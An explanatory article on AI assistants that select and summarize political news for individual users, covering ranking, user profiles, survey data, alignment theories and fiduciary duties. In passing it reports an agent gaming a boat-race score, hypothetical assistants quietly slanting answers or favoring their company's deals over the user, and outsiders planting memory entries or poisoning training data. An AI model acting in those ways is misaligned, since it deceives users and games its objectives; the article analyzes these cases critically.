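# Personal AI Assistants That Filter Political Information for Their Users

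## What a political information assistant does

A political information assistant is an AI system that selects, shortens and explains political news for one user. It may also sort the calls, texts and emails the user receives from political campaigns. Hardly any company sells a product under this name. Instead, general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini do this work when they prepare morning briefings, answer questions about candidates and summarize inboxes. An assistant's digest is the short set of items it selects and delivers to the user.

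Suppose that, in the last week before a midterm election, a voter's assistant goes through forty news articles, sixty emails and a dozen text messages overnight. At seven in the morning she gets half a page: a court ruling on a housing law, two lines on the governor's race, and notes that the school board will now meet on Thursday and that nine campaign messages need no reply. If the articles averaged 800 words, the news alone came to 32,000 words, and the digest has about 250. She wanted most of the rest removed, but she has only the digest to judge whether she would have cut the same 99%.

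### From forty articles to half a page

The assistant first gathers candidate items from the sources it can reach. Some publishers block AI crawlers, others charge for access, and a county race may have no written coverage at all. Products also search different sources. *Google AI Mode starts rolling out Search agents* (9to5Google, 2026) reports that Google's information agents search blogs, news sites and social posts for changes relevant to a user's question. Google's Daily Brief, a morning digest, instead draws on the user's own email, calendar and past chats. If the voter's local paper blocks the crawler, the assistant can't use the paper's report on the sheriff's race at any later step, and the voter can't tell from the results that it is missing.

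Next the assistant consults the user profile, meaning whatever it stores or infers about her, including her political views. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse* lists what Pulse, a daily digest the company is now retiring, used to choose items: saved memories, past chats, thumbs up or down on earlier items, direct requests, connected apps where the user had allowed them, and current news close to topics the user had already explored. This step loses information about the user. A profile can record that she opened six stories on immigration but miss that she opened them in annoyance, or for a letter she was writing. She can correct some of this. Pulse, for example, let people read and delete the feedback they had given. Inferences that the model draws afresh from old conversations are harder to find, because there may be no entry for her to open.

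Ranking removes the most items. The assistant ranks the candidate items and keeps only the top few, perhaps six. A story ranked seventh is left out, just like the sheriff's race, and the voter will learn of it only if a colleague or a radio bulletin mentions it. Feedback buttons do little to correct this, because she can give a thumbs-down only to items she receives. Pulse also let users request topics for the next day, but this helps only those who already know the topic exists.

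The assistant then summarizes the articles it has kept. When it cuts an 800-word report to two sentences, it may drop the name of the person who made the allegation, the other side's reply, or the "may" in front of the verb. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* that older intermediaries such as search engines and feeds influence which information people see, whereas language models also alter the information before anyone sees it. In principle, the user can detect a bad summary by opening the original, but the summary is meant to spare her that. As Xia and colleagues observe, she therefore has little reason to look for mistakes.

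Information can be lost even at delivery, because the timing, order and lifespan of a digest all matter. Google generates its Daily Brief once each morning and doesn't let users choose the time. Pulse items disappeared after a day unless the user saved them or started a conversation from them. A user who suspected that her digest had spent a month being harder on one candidate than another would have had few old digests to check.

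An assistant can also screen messages that other people send to the user. It receives calls, texts, emails and chats from political campaigns first, and may summarize, hide or answer them. A crude filter can mistake a notice about a changed polling place for another appeal for money. The user can still find the notice if the original is kept in a folder, but a call that the assistant turned away may leave no record, and the caller may not know that a machine made the decision.

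### Editors, search engines and feeds

Like a political information assistant, newspaper editors discard most of what reaches them and rewrite much of the rest. But every subscriber gets the same front page, so a rival paper or a slighted candidate can point to it and complain. A search engine responds only when the user enters a query and, in its traditional form, returns a list of links for the user to choose from. Social media feeds are closer to the assistant because they personalize the selection, but they mostly show posts in their writers' own words, often with strangers' objections underneath.

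An assistant rewrites information as an editor does and selects it for each user as a feed does, and it can also take actions. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) introduced Gemini Spark, an agent that keeps working in the background after the user has closed her laptop. Google designed it to ask before spending money or sending an email. Setting an inbox rule or leaving an item out of a summary is a much smaller act, and an assistant that asked permission for each omission would not save the user any time.

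People use these assistants in private. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analyzed 4.30 million conversations between people and AI systems and found political content in 3.9% of them. In those political conversations, people wanted information, a draft or help with a document far more often than they wanted to state an opinion. The users had agreed to release their conversations or had shared them publicly, so the percentage can't be generalized to all users. Zu contrasts these conversations with social media, where people speak before an audience. Without an audience, people probably find it easier to ask a naive question about a ballot measure, but there are also no outsiders who might catch a slant. If an assistant gives two neighbors different accounts of the same debate, neither neighbor sees both accounts, and neither do the candidates.

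### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

The idea of such an assistant predates the technology. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, imagined a software agent that would read every newspaper and newswire, follow every broadcast, and write a summary for a single reader. He called the result the "Daily Me" and looked forward to it. He also proposed a "Daily Us" for times, such as a Sunday afternoon, when the same reader might want more serendipity.

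The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the phrase as a warning in *Republic.com* (2001). He argued that a democracy needs citizens to encounter material they would not have chosen and to share at least some experiences, and that perfect filtering endangers both. He also cited a finding from social psychology that like-minded people who discuss a question among themselves tend to end up with a more extreme view than they started with.

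In Sunstein's account, readers do the filtering themselves. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the internet activist Eli Pariser worried instead about companies doing it. He had noticed that Facebook was dropping his conservative friends from his feed, without asking him, because he clicked more often on links from his liberal friends. He describes each person as alone in a bubble that they cannot see from inside and never chose to enter. Sunstein wrote mainly about filters driven by stated preferences, what people say they want to see, and Pariser about filters driven by revealed preferences, what their clicks suggest they want. An assistant can use both at once, and they may conflict. For example, the voter may have asked for less coverage of the polls and then opened every poll story she was sent.

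Filter bubbles and echo chambers are different, though writers often treat the terms as synonyms. A filter bubble is a narrowed range of information that results from personalized selection, and a person can be in one without talking to anybody. An echo chamber is a social arrangement in which people hear their own views back from others who share them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen added in 2020 that an echo chamber teaches its members to distrust outsiders. Showing someone the missing articles may be enough to remedy a filter bubble, but a member of an echo chamber can read the same articles and dismiss them because of who wrote them. An assistant could create a filter bubble through ranking alone, but it would have to repeat the user's opinions to her and disparage the sources that contradict them to produce something like an echo chamber. Researchers dispute how often either happens.

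### How many people get news and voting information from AI

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its Digital News Report, found that 10% of people worldwide used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% of respondents called AI their main source. Use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. It was also above average among people extremely interested in news (19%) and those on the far left (16%) and far right (15%).

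These users also ask chatbots for more than headlines. Across 45 markets, 42% asked follow-up questions, 34% had a chatbot summarize the news, and a third asked whether a news source was reliable, a judgment readers once made themselves or left to an editor. Many say they check the original sources. The institute found that 4% of all respondents in 27 markets said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the underlying source, compared with 19% from search. The gap is weak evidence of carelessness, because only 9% of people in those markets used chatbots for news, and among those users the rate is roughly four in ten.

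Surveys differ on whether more people in the United States are getting news from chatbots. Press Gazette noted that the Reuters Institute's figures showed no rise there or in the United Kingdom. But Haner (2026), in the Pew Research Center's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reported that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025. Both results can be right, because Pew's figure includes occasional users, while the institute's measures use in a given week. Pew also found that about 65% of Americans never got news from chatbots. Of those who ever did, 57% said they encountered inaccurate information at least sometimes.

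Many more people encounter information selected by AI without having asked for it. Another Pew report, Eddy's *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (2026), found that 77% of US adults see such summaries at least sometimes.

Estimates for voting are further apart. Cameron Hickey, the chief executive of the National Conference on Citizenship, told Reuters that about 25% of eligible US voters had asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote (*US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, The Jerusalem Post). Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported that 8% of adults in a Pew survey were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. The survey covered 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since someone who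 asked about one candidate two years ago could count toward Hickey's figure but not Pew's. Pew's survey also closed more than two weeks before election day. Pew's figure is the firmer one for the 2026 midterms, and 8% of American adults is still about 20 million people.

In a May poll of 1,892 registered voters, reported in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 63% were uncomfortable with letting a chatbot help them choose a candidate.

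People who use AI assistants for political information may have a practical reason. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles County voter who faced dozens of local contests she knew little about. She photographed her ballot and asked Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for help.

### Digest and inbox products

Taylor had to ask, but the newer products work unprompted. Google's Daily Brief, which launched for paying US subscribers in 2026, collects urgent updates from Gmail and events from the calendar, ranks them by the user's goals and suggests next steps. The information agents became available in June 2026, starting with subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan. *Google takes first steps toward an AI product* (Munis, 2026) reports that in January Google had already added AI summaries of email threads to Gmail and given a small group of testers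 an "AI Inbox" that briefs them on their mail and draws up to-do lists.

OpenAI now steers Pulse users toward scheduled tasks, which can produce a daily briefing from past chats and emails. It also offers a more ambitious agent, the "dot", which keeps working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), dots began rolling out on September 29, and by the end of October some US subscribers could have theirs text them unprompted with updates that might be relevant. ChatGPT users could also connect their iCloud mail and have the assistant catch them up on it. Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser can all summarize a single article on the page.

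The companies' own descriptions use everyday examples, such as tomato varieties, hiking trails, credit card statements, and deadlines from the children's school. But campaign emails arrive in the same inbox as the school's, and a briefing on current events will include politics unless someone decides to leave it out.

Someone has already made many of these decisions. OpenAI wrote that Pulse should balance personalization with discovery, so that people would see new topics as well as familiar ones. That aim is sensible, and it reflects the company's view of how much unfamiliar material its users should see. The voter with the half-page digest has her own views, some of which she has stated and some of which the assistant has guessed. An assistant could turn the same forty articles into three different digests, depending on whether it did what she asked, tried to keep her well informed, or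 gave each party equal space. This raises the question of whose judgment should govern the selection.

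## What the assistant should serve: wishes, knowledge or balance

Suppose the voter with the half-page digest adds an instruction to her settings: "Keep me informed, but nothing from the other party." A week later the state auditor, a member of that party, publishes a report on the candidate the voter supports for governor. The candidate has claimed credit for 4,000 new homes, but the auditor can find only 1,500. The assistant has until seven in the morning to decide whether to include the report. The first half of the voter's instruction is a reason to include it, and the second half may be a reason to leave it out.

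### Six ways to read one instruction

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean the fit between what a system does and what people want from it, or ought to want, but they disagree about which of these matters. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six goals that people often confuse. An assistant would handle the voter's request differently under each goal.

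| Goal | What the assistant does | The voter's digest |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | No audit, because the auditor belongs to the other party |
| Expressed intentions | What she means by the instruction | The audit, if she only meant to block speeches and appeals for money |
| Revealed preferences | What her behavior suggests she prefers | The audit, if she usually opens stories about her candidate |
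| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | The audit, if she would want it once she knew it existed |
| Interests | What is best for her, objectively speaking | The audit, because she is about to vote on this man's record |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that | Perhaps the audit and the candidate's reply, perhaps equal space for both parties |

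Instructions fail when a system takes them too literally. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did. Gabriel also cites an AI agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points and circled to collect them without ever finishing the race. An assistant told to block everything from the other party's officials would also block a county clerk's notice about a changed polling place if the clerk belonged to that party. An assistant that follows the user's intention avoids that mistake, but people can form clear intentions based on false information.

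Revealed preferences are convenient because the assistant already has the data. But many different sets of preferences fit the same clicks, and clicks cover only the choices a person has faced. The voter's reading history can't show what she wants the first time her own candidate misleads her. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had little may learn to hope for little. Similarly, a voter whose county lost its newspaper years ago may no longer miss news of the sheriff. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a Google DeepMind report with Gabriel as its first author, adds that people may click on a link without benefiting from it or expressing their values.

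Informed preferences deal with ignorance, but nobody can observe them, so somebody has to correct the preferences the voter shows. Information doesn't guarantee good ends either. Gabriel, following David Hume, argues that a fully informed and instrumentally rational person can still want anything at all, which could include a one-sided digest. Interests are less arbitrary than they may sound, because most people accept a core of goods such as health, security, education and autonomy. But a person's interests don't determine what she may do to others, so Gabriel moves on to values.

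There he finds two difficulties: which values to choose and who may choose them. He wants AI developers to look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than for the true moral theory. The political reason, according to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), is that without principles people have agreed on together, some would impose their views on others.

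The argument over political information is mostly about whether an assistant should serve the user's stated preferences, the user's epistemic interests or balance. Epistemic interests are a user's interests in having accurate, well-supported and sufficiently complete beliefs. Balance, one of the values an assistant might serve, is the rule that competing political sides get comparable presence or treatment, whatever the user asks for.

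### Doing what she asked

A voter already has the right to ignore political messages. She can cancel a newspaper or throw away a leaflet without giving a reason, and nobody expects the mail carrier to make sure she reads it first. If her assistant second-guesses her instruction to filter out such material, she has less control over what she reads than when she did the sorting herself.

In *Speech Engines Goes Gold* (2014), the legal scholar James Grimmelmann defends a similar view of search engines, describing them as advisers to their users. He argues that disagreement over which results are right does not justify regulation, but that the law may forbid dishonesty. By that standard, an assistant may leave out the audit if the voter asks it to, but it may not tell her that there was no news about her candidate.

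In *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?*, Joshi (2024) imagines a dial between agreeableness and exposure to diverse views, and concludes by elimination that users should set it. Companies might not profit from assistants that disagree with their customers. A government that required diverse views would infringe freedom of speech, and its auditors would have to read intimate conversations to enforce the rule. But Joshi also expects people to favor assistants that seem like-minded, so users would be the most tempted to turn the dial toward agreement.

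The main objection to following stated preferences is that people form them in ignorance. The voter wrote her instruction after a week of attack ads and did not foresee the audit. She can't reconsider, because she never sees what she is missing. The assistant could address this by telling her at the foot of the digest that it held back eleven items, one of them an audit of the candidate she supports, and letting her open it. She would still decide, with better information. But the notice would give her some of the news she asked not to get, and if one appeared every morning, she might stop reading it.

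The political scientist Andrew Hall wants users to state their political wishes openly so that assistants don't have to guess. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, he gives the example of a user who asks what she should think about restricting gender-affirming care for minors. An assistant that has inferred her support for trans inclusion could quietly give her the best case against restriction. She would agree without learning that several European countries have adopted stricter guidelines. Hall would rather she picked a political lens from a menu, so that she knows which one she is using. US government guidance would permit this. It tells developers not to build partisan judgments into a model's answers on purpose, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

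Hall built a prototype that answers a political question neutrally and then offers the same question through a choice of ideological personas. He also sketches three designs for commercial chatbots:

- The chatbot invites the user to try a lens after it has answered. Few users may accept.
- It shows two perspectives side by side. Users may find this tiring, and someone has to pick the two.
- It asks for a persona before any political conversation starts. Most conversations aren't political, and people may forget what they chose.

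A daily digest would probably need a standing choice of this last sort, and so would inherit the problem of forgetting.

Hall's research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer supports his distrust of guessing a user's politics. Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to charged questions and Republicans preferred right-leaning ones, but both groups liked neutral answers best. An assistant that correctly inferred a user's party could therefore still give her an answer she liked less than a neutral one. (Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, which makes its own AI models.) Declared lenses would end hidden inference but would not remedy users' lack of knowledge, since the voter's instruction was already as explicit as any menu choice. The order of answers in Hall's prototype offers better protection, because everyone reads the neutral answer before choosing a slant.

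### Keeping her informed

Defenders of epistemic interests think a voter's assistant has a job similar to that of a governor's press aide. The governor needs to see damaging stories in the morning clippings so that he isn't surprised at a press conference. An aide who left them all out would soon be fired, even if the governor had once said in anger that he never wanted to read a certain columnist again.

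*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) supports this view with a general argument that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards that suit its role rather than match one individual's preferences. According to the paper, developers already do something like this. The people who rate a model's answers during training mostly apply standards such as harmlessness, rather than report what they would enjoy as users, and the model learns an approximation of those standards from their ratings. It is hard to call a political information assistant good if it keeps quiet about the audit. But a good assistant also follows instructions, so the same conflict arises between the role's own standards.

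Respect for autonomy can also favor informing a voter against her wishes. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Lazar and Cuéllar, 2025) describes cognitive autonomy as the capacity to shape one's beliefs and actions in ways one would endorse under favorable conditions for deliberation. A voter who doesn't know her candidate's record has less of this capacity, even if she chose not to know.

The usual objection is paternalism, which means overriding a person's choice for her own good. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, tests this objection on a case designed to exclude other complaints. A developer decides that users would be better off with an assistant that pushes back more often. It announces and explains the change in advance, and goes ahead although it expects engagement to fall. The update overrides custom instructions that some users had written. Lange argues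 that the developer has wronged these users even if it is right about what is good for them, because they never authorized it to act on its view of their good. He compares the developer to a trustee who invests competently but lets her own ideology guide the investments.

An update that switched off the voter's filter would fit this description closely. However, Lange gives developers wide latitude over a product's initial design, arguing that users enroll in the system as they find it. By this reasoning, a company could put unwelcome audits in every digest from the first day without wronging anyone, but adding the same rule a year later would wrong every user who had filtered them out. A voter who signed up without reading the product description may see little difference between the two cases. Lange also recommends that developers consider configurable alternatives, which would help her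 in either case.

Someone also has to decide what is true. That is easy for the audit, because reporters can count houses, but much harder for a claim that a tax plan would slow the state's economy. Stray (2025) points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that even complete accuracy would not be enough, because people can mislead with true facts by omitting some, cherry-picking others or framing them badly. A rule that every item must be true also doesn't help an assistant choose six articles from forty true ones. Someone has to judge which are important, and political opponents disagree about that as much as about anything else.

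Defenders can reply with a more modest standard, under which the assistant reports who made an allegation, what evidence they offered and who disputes it, without ruling on the dispute. The assistant also passes on every correction to something it told the user earlier. This standard is workable for summaries but helps much less with ranking, because the assistant still needs some view of what matters to the user.

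### Asking what she would want on reflection

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, propose that recommender systems serve considered preferences, the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. This goal is somewhere between giving users what they want and doing what is good for them. Behavior is a poor guide to considered preferences, since many people complain about the tone of online debate and still open the posts that make them angry.

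Their argument starts from how social media feeds work. A platform collects candidate posts and ranks them, usually by a weighted sum of predicted clicks and likes, survey-based signals of quality, and scores from content-policy checks. It then reorders the list for secondary aims such as variety. The system learns what a post is about and who will like it mainly from the recorded behavior of very many people. The platform therefore has a reason to watch everybody closely and grow as large as it can. Users have trouble steering their feeds because they train the system mostly by scrolling.

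A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can read the post itself along with a description of what the user wants. Lazar and colleagues say a recommender built this way needs at least four parts. The first is a profile of the user's preferences, and of relevant social values, that can be read and corrected. The second is a record of what the user has already seen, including how varied it was. The third is a way of finding new items, on one platform or across the web, and the fourth is a reasoning step that ranks them. The user could ask why a story appeared and edit the sentence in her profile that caused it to appear.

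Such an assistant could first ask the voter whether "nothing from the other party" covers only speeches and fundraising, or also findings about people she may vote for. If she says she is tired of being shouted at but wants to know if her candidate is making things up, the assistant would include the audit in her digest on her authority. Lazar and Cuéllar distinguish tools that help people reach goals they already have from tools that help people work out what their goals should be, and this conversation would partly serve the second purpose.

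Lazar and colleagues also respond to critics. They admit that there is no easy solution for users who would rather not answer questions. They consider the fear of filter bubbles exaggerated, because most people don't shut themselves in one even though they already can, and because users can ask an agent for variety. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because until recently anyone who wanted a bubble had to build it source by source. Few people bothered, but we can't conclude from this that few will when they can ask an agent for one in a single sentence.

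The assistant may infer what the voter would choose with better information and more self-control, instead of asking her. That inference is hard to tell apart from an opinion about what is good for her, so the objection to paternalism applies again. She is protected only if she can see the inference and reject it. A readable profile helps her do this, but Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning a model displays doesn't perfectly reflect how it reached its answer.

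### Giving each side its due

The arguments so far concern one woman and her assistant. Balance is meant to protect people outside that relationship, such as the other party's candidate, who can't see the digest. If one company's model writes digests for tens of millions of people, a slight slant in its defaults reaches all of them.

Lazar (2024), in *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, argues that existing theories of free expression offer little guidance to anyone who decides which speakers get attention. They typically assume that a healthy public sphere will emerge once the limits of free speech are right. He regards the power to distribute attention as a form of governing power, and those who hold it have to justify what they use it for, how they use it and why they should be the ones to have it. He writes mainly about the large social media platforms, but a company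 that chooses default digests for a whole country holds the same type of power.

The simplest form of balance is equal space, but this can easily distort the news, for example when prosecutors charge one candidate with fraud in the same week that the other opens a bridge. Stray considers two other standards and rejects both. Developers could train a model to have no effect on how people vote, but it would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, to keep people from changing their minds. They could also tell it to be objective, but that gives it no way to decide which facts matter most.

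Stray's own definition, "maximum equal approval," adapts Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view. Researchers show people on each side of a controversial question several possible answers. They ask whether each answer fairly represents the person's view, among others, not whether it is the answer the person wanted. Among the answers that all sides approve at an equal rate, the neutral one has the highest rate.

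Suppose 80% of the left and 30% of the right approve of answer A, 55% of each approve of answer B, and 20% of each approve of answer C. Stray's rule picks B. Surveys rarely show exactly equal approval, so a developer would have to either allow some margin or pick the answer with the highest approval from its least satisfied side. If 80% of one side and 60% of the other approved of a fourth answer, the second method would pick it, but a narrow margin would exclude it and B would win, although more people on both sides approved of the fourth answer. A narrow margin puts equality between the sides ahead of how many people are satisfied, and some voters would reasonably prefer the reverse.

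Nobody can run a survey for every question, so Stray suggests training a model to predict what each side would say. To illustrate the idea, he asked a small Llama model whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, and repeated the question until he had three different answers. One leaned toward no, one toward yes, and the third set out arguments for each position. He expects the third to come closest to his standard, but thinks perhaps only 20% of each side would approve of even the best possible answer, since partisans tend to see careful coverage of a bitter dispute as biased against them.

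Critics of balance worry about false equivalence, which means treating a weak position as if it were as good as a strong one. Stray replies that his rule rests on the equal dignity of people and doesn't imply that their ideas have equal merit. He says that most people who ask about the shape of the earth don't need both sides, but that a user who believes it is flat should see the best arguments for and against that belief, in the hope that the latter persuade him. This is a good answer for a conversation, but it is less convincing for a half-page digest, where every weak argument displaces other news.

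Someone also has to decide which sides count, which Stray calls perhaps the hardest part of his proposal. He would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and he thinks a practical test could handle perhaps three to five groups. Whoever chooses the groups regains much of the power the rule was meant to remove. An adversary could also make a fringe position look popular by planting material in a model's training data.

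His definition leaves room for the voter's instruction because he offers it as a default, which a user can override. Strict balance allows no such override, so it would put the other party's statements in her digest every morning against her wishes. She could switch to a less scrupulous assistant the same day.

### What the law of loyalty settles

A fiduciary, such as a trustee, is legally required to act for another person's benefit. Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that conversational agents should meet a fiduciary standard like the one that binds lawyers, doctors and investment managers. The idea is attractive here because fiduciary law has long dealt with people who know more than the clients who depend on them.

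A duty of loyalty deals well with conflicts between the company's interests and the user's. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and picks the more expensive one because the agent's company has a deal with the seller. The agent has stayed within her limit, but a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential statement of US law on people who act for others, bars an agent from using its position to take a material benefit from a third party unless the principal, the person it acts for, gives informed consent. Applied to political assistants, this rule would stop a company from selling a campaign a place in a voter's digest without the voter's informed consent.

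Lange extends this to engagement. A developer that profits from the time users spend with the assistant has a conflict of interest when it decides how the assistant responds, and in his view the conflict breaches loyalty even if it harms no user. The developer should remove the conflict if it can. If it can't, it should shield its design decisions from the conflict, and if that fails, it should stop the conflicted activity.

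The law offers support both for following the user's wishes and for serving her knowledge. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, explains that a legal agent is an extension of the principal. The agent must interpret instructions as the principal would now wish and, under the Restatement, must obey all lawful ones. Some other fiduciaries, such as trustees, substitute their own judgment of the beneficiary's best interests for hers. DeMott, who was the reporter for the Restatement, quotes Justice Felix Frankfurter's remark that to call a man a fiduciary "only begins analysis." If the voter's assistant resembles an agent, it should keep her filter, interpreted as she meant it, but if it resembles a trustee, it should include the audit.

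The duty of candor plainly requires the company to tell the voter how her filter works, but it is much less clear that it requires the assistant to tell her what the auditor found. The duty mainly covers facts about the relationship itself, which for Lange include changes to the model, its memory or its persona. The Restatement also leaves some room for chosen ignorance, because an agent who wants consent to a conflict of interest must disclose the material facts except those the principal has shown she doesn't wish to know. That exception applies only to such consent, so it is at most an analogy here.

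It is also uncertain whether these duties apply to AI assistants at all. Riedl and Desai warn against equating software with human agents, who agree to serve and can face penalties. Lange therefore places the duties on the developer. He argues that they arise when a company builds a product, presents it as acting for the user and invites her to rely on it. In his view, a general assistant qualifies after months of use with custom instructions and accumulated personal context. Lina Khan and David Pozen had criticized an earlier proposal to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries, citing built-in conflicts of interest, the difficulty of enforcement at scale, and the danger that the label would displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting his claim to long-term use of assistants and proposing fiduciary duties in addition to regulation.

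### When other citizens come first

An assistant that serves its user perfectly could still harm other people. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* discusses whether developers should consider only the user or also the preferences and well-being of others. It notes that models trained to satisfy users can harm society, citing the pursuit of engagement and the related spread of misinformation online as an example.

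The law sets the firmest limit. An agent has to follow only lawful instructions, and in Riedl and Desai's words the principal's authority "never supersedes the law." Gabriel mentions a broader limit, John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm others. Under that principle, filtering a voter's own reading is very different from dealing with other people on her behalf. If the assistant sends her neighbors a slanted summary of the governor's race, or answers a campaign's text message in her name, they may rely on what it tells them, and her taste for one-sided news doesn't entitle it to deceive them. If it leaves the other party's speeches out of her digest, that party loses one listener, but its candidates' right to speak doesn't include a right to her attention.

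The effects could add up if millions of people did the same. Sunstein's argument that democracy needs citizens to encounter material they didn't choose is about this combined effect. Lazar and Cuéllar add that democracy is valuable partly because citizens take part themselves. People with different interests deal with one another directly and come to see decisions from a more public point of view, and no software agent can do that for them. The voter may have a civic duty to hear the other side, but that wouldn't entitle her assistant to enforce it. An accountant who believes a client should give more to charity can say so, but can't give the client's money away. A company would need good evidence of public harm to override the voter's explicit and lawful choice about her own reading, and it would still face Gabriel's question of who gave it the right to decide.

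Other citizens have a much stronger claim when the user has given no instruction. Many users never will, so the company's default determines what they see. A default that treats the main sides fairly overrides nobody's choice, and a company that picks a slanted one can't say that users asked for it. The voter can still narrow her own digest with a one-sentence instruction. If she does, her assistant may leave out the other candidate's housing plan, but it must not misdescribe the plan, because that would wrong the candidate and mislead the voter.

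## How wishes become a ranked digest

Whatever its goal, an assistant usually ranks articles by scoring each one. Part of the score depends on the assistant's assumptions about its user, so the process begins with the user profile.

### What goes into a user profile

A profile draws on the voter's instructions, her behavior (such as which stories she opens and how long she reads them), and the assistant's memory, which consists of notes it writes about her and uses in later conversations.

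OpenAI has twice changed how ChatGPT writes these notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version, from April 2024, saved facts during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember an upcoming trip. In April 2025 the company added a background process called dreaming, which reads past chats and decides what to keep. In 2026 it rebuilt the memory system around that process. The new version also revises old notes, so a trip planned for July is later recorded as one the user took in July.

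OpenAI wants the system to pick up instructions about how to respond, personal constraints such as being vegetarian, and facts that imply a preference, such as living near San Francisco. For a voter, the equivalents might be a request to leave out opinion polls, a registration that keeps her out of party primaries, and a home in a county with a close sheriff's race. The assistant has to guess at implied preferences. It can reasonably show her news about the sheriff's race because of where she lives, but it should not assume that she votes like her neighbors.

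Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined what ChatGPT had saved about its users. Eighty users, most of them in Europe and the United States, obtained their chat histories under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and donated them. Sixty-five of the histories contained memory entries, 2,050 in all. The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember," "save" and "note that," and found a request in only 84 cases (4%), so ChatGPT had created the rest without being asked.

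A keyword search can miss requests phrased in other words, such as "from now on, keep it short," so the true share of unrequested entries may be a little lower. But Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, got a similar result with a search that allowed for misspellings and also covered Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. They found that more than 95% of entries in the histories of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan were not explicitly requested. Both studies cover notes from before the 2026 redesign. The newer process is designed to work in the background, so users probably request an even smaller share now.

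Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the entries. It labeled 52% as containing psychological content, such as a goal, a fear or a belief, and 28% as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it. About 7% held data from the GDPR's special categories, which include health, religion and political opinions, and most of those concerned health. These percentages are approximate, because the model's labels for personal data agreed with the researchers' own only 74% of the time. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive facts unless the user asked.

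Dash and colleagues found direct support in the user's own words for 84% of the entries. Even a supported entry can mislead if it records something temporary as permanent. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT turned passing symptoms into lasting diagnoses. Similarly, the voter might ask for the best arguments against rent control because her daughter has to make them in a school debate. If the assistant records that she opposes rent control, it may choose her housing news on that basis for years.

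Users can look for mistakes in what an assistant remembers about them. ChatGPT now offers a summary of its memory, which users can correct. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes a related feature that lists the stored information behind a particular answer and lets the user edit or delete it. But CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found chatbots bringing back memories that users had deleted. Outsiders can also plant entries in a chatbot's memory. CJR noted that, as of April 2026, nobody had directly tested how memory and similar features change the news and sources a chatbot presents.

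### Wishes and clicks

The political material people click on often differs from what they say they want, so an assistant may produce a different digest depending on whether it fills a user's profile from clicks or from stated wishes.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared stated and revealed preferences on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets chosen by the platform's algorithm, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement such as replies and retweets. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

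Twitter's algorithm chose tweets that were angrier, more partisan and more hostile to the other side than those in the chronological feed. Users liked its selection very slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Earlier tests at Twitter had shown that the algorithm kept people on the platform longer.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's stated preferences. The new top ten had less anger and less partisanship than the algorithm's top ten. However, almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, which reduced cross-party exposure. Attacks on the user's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

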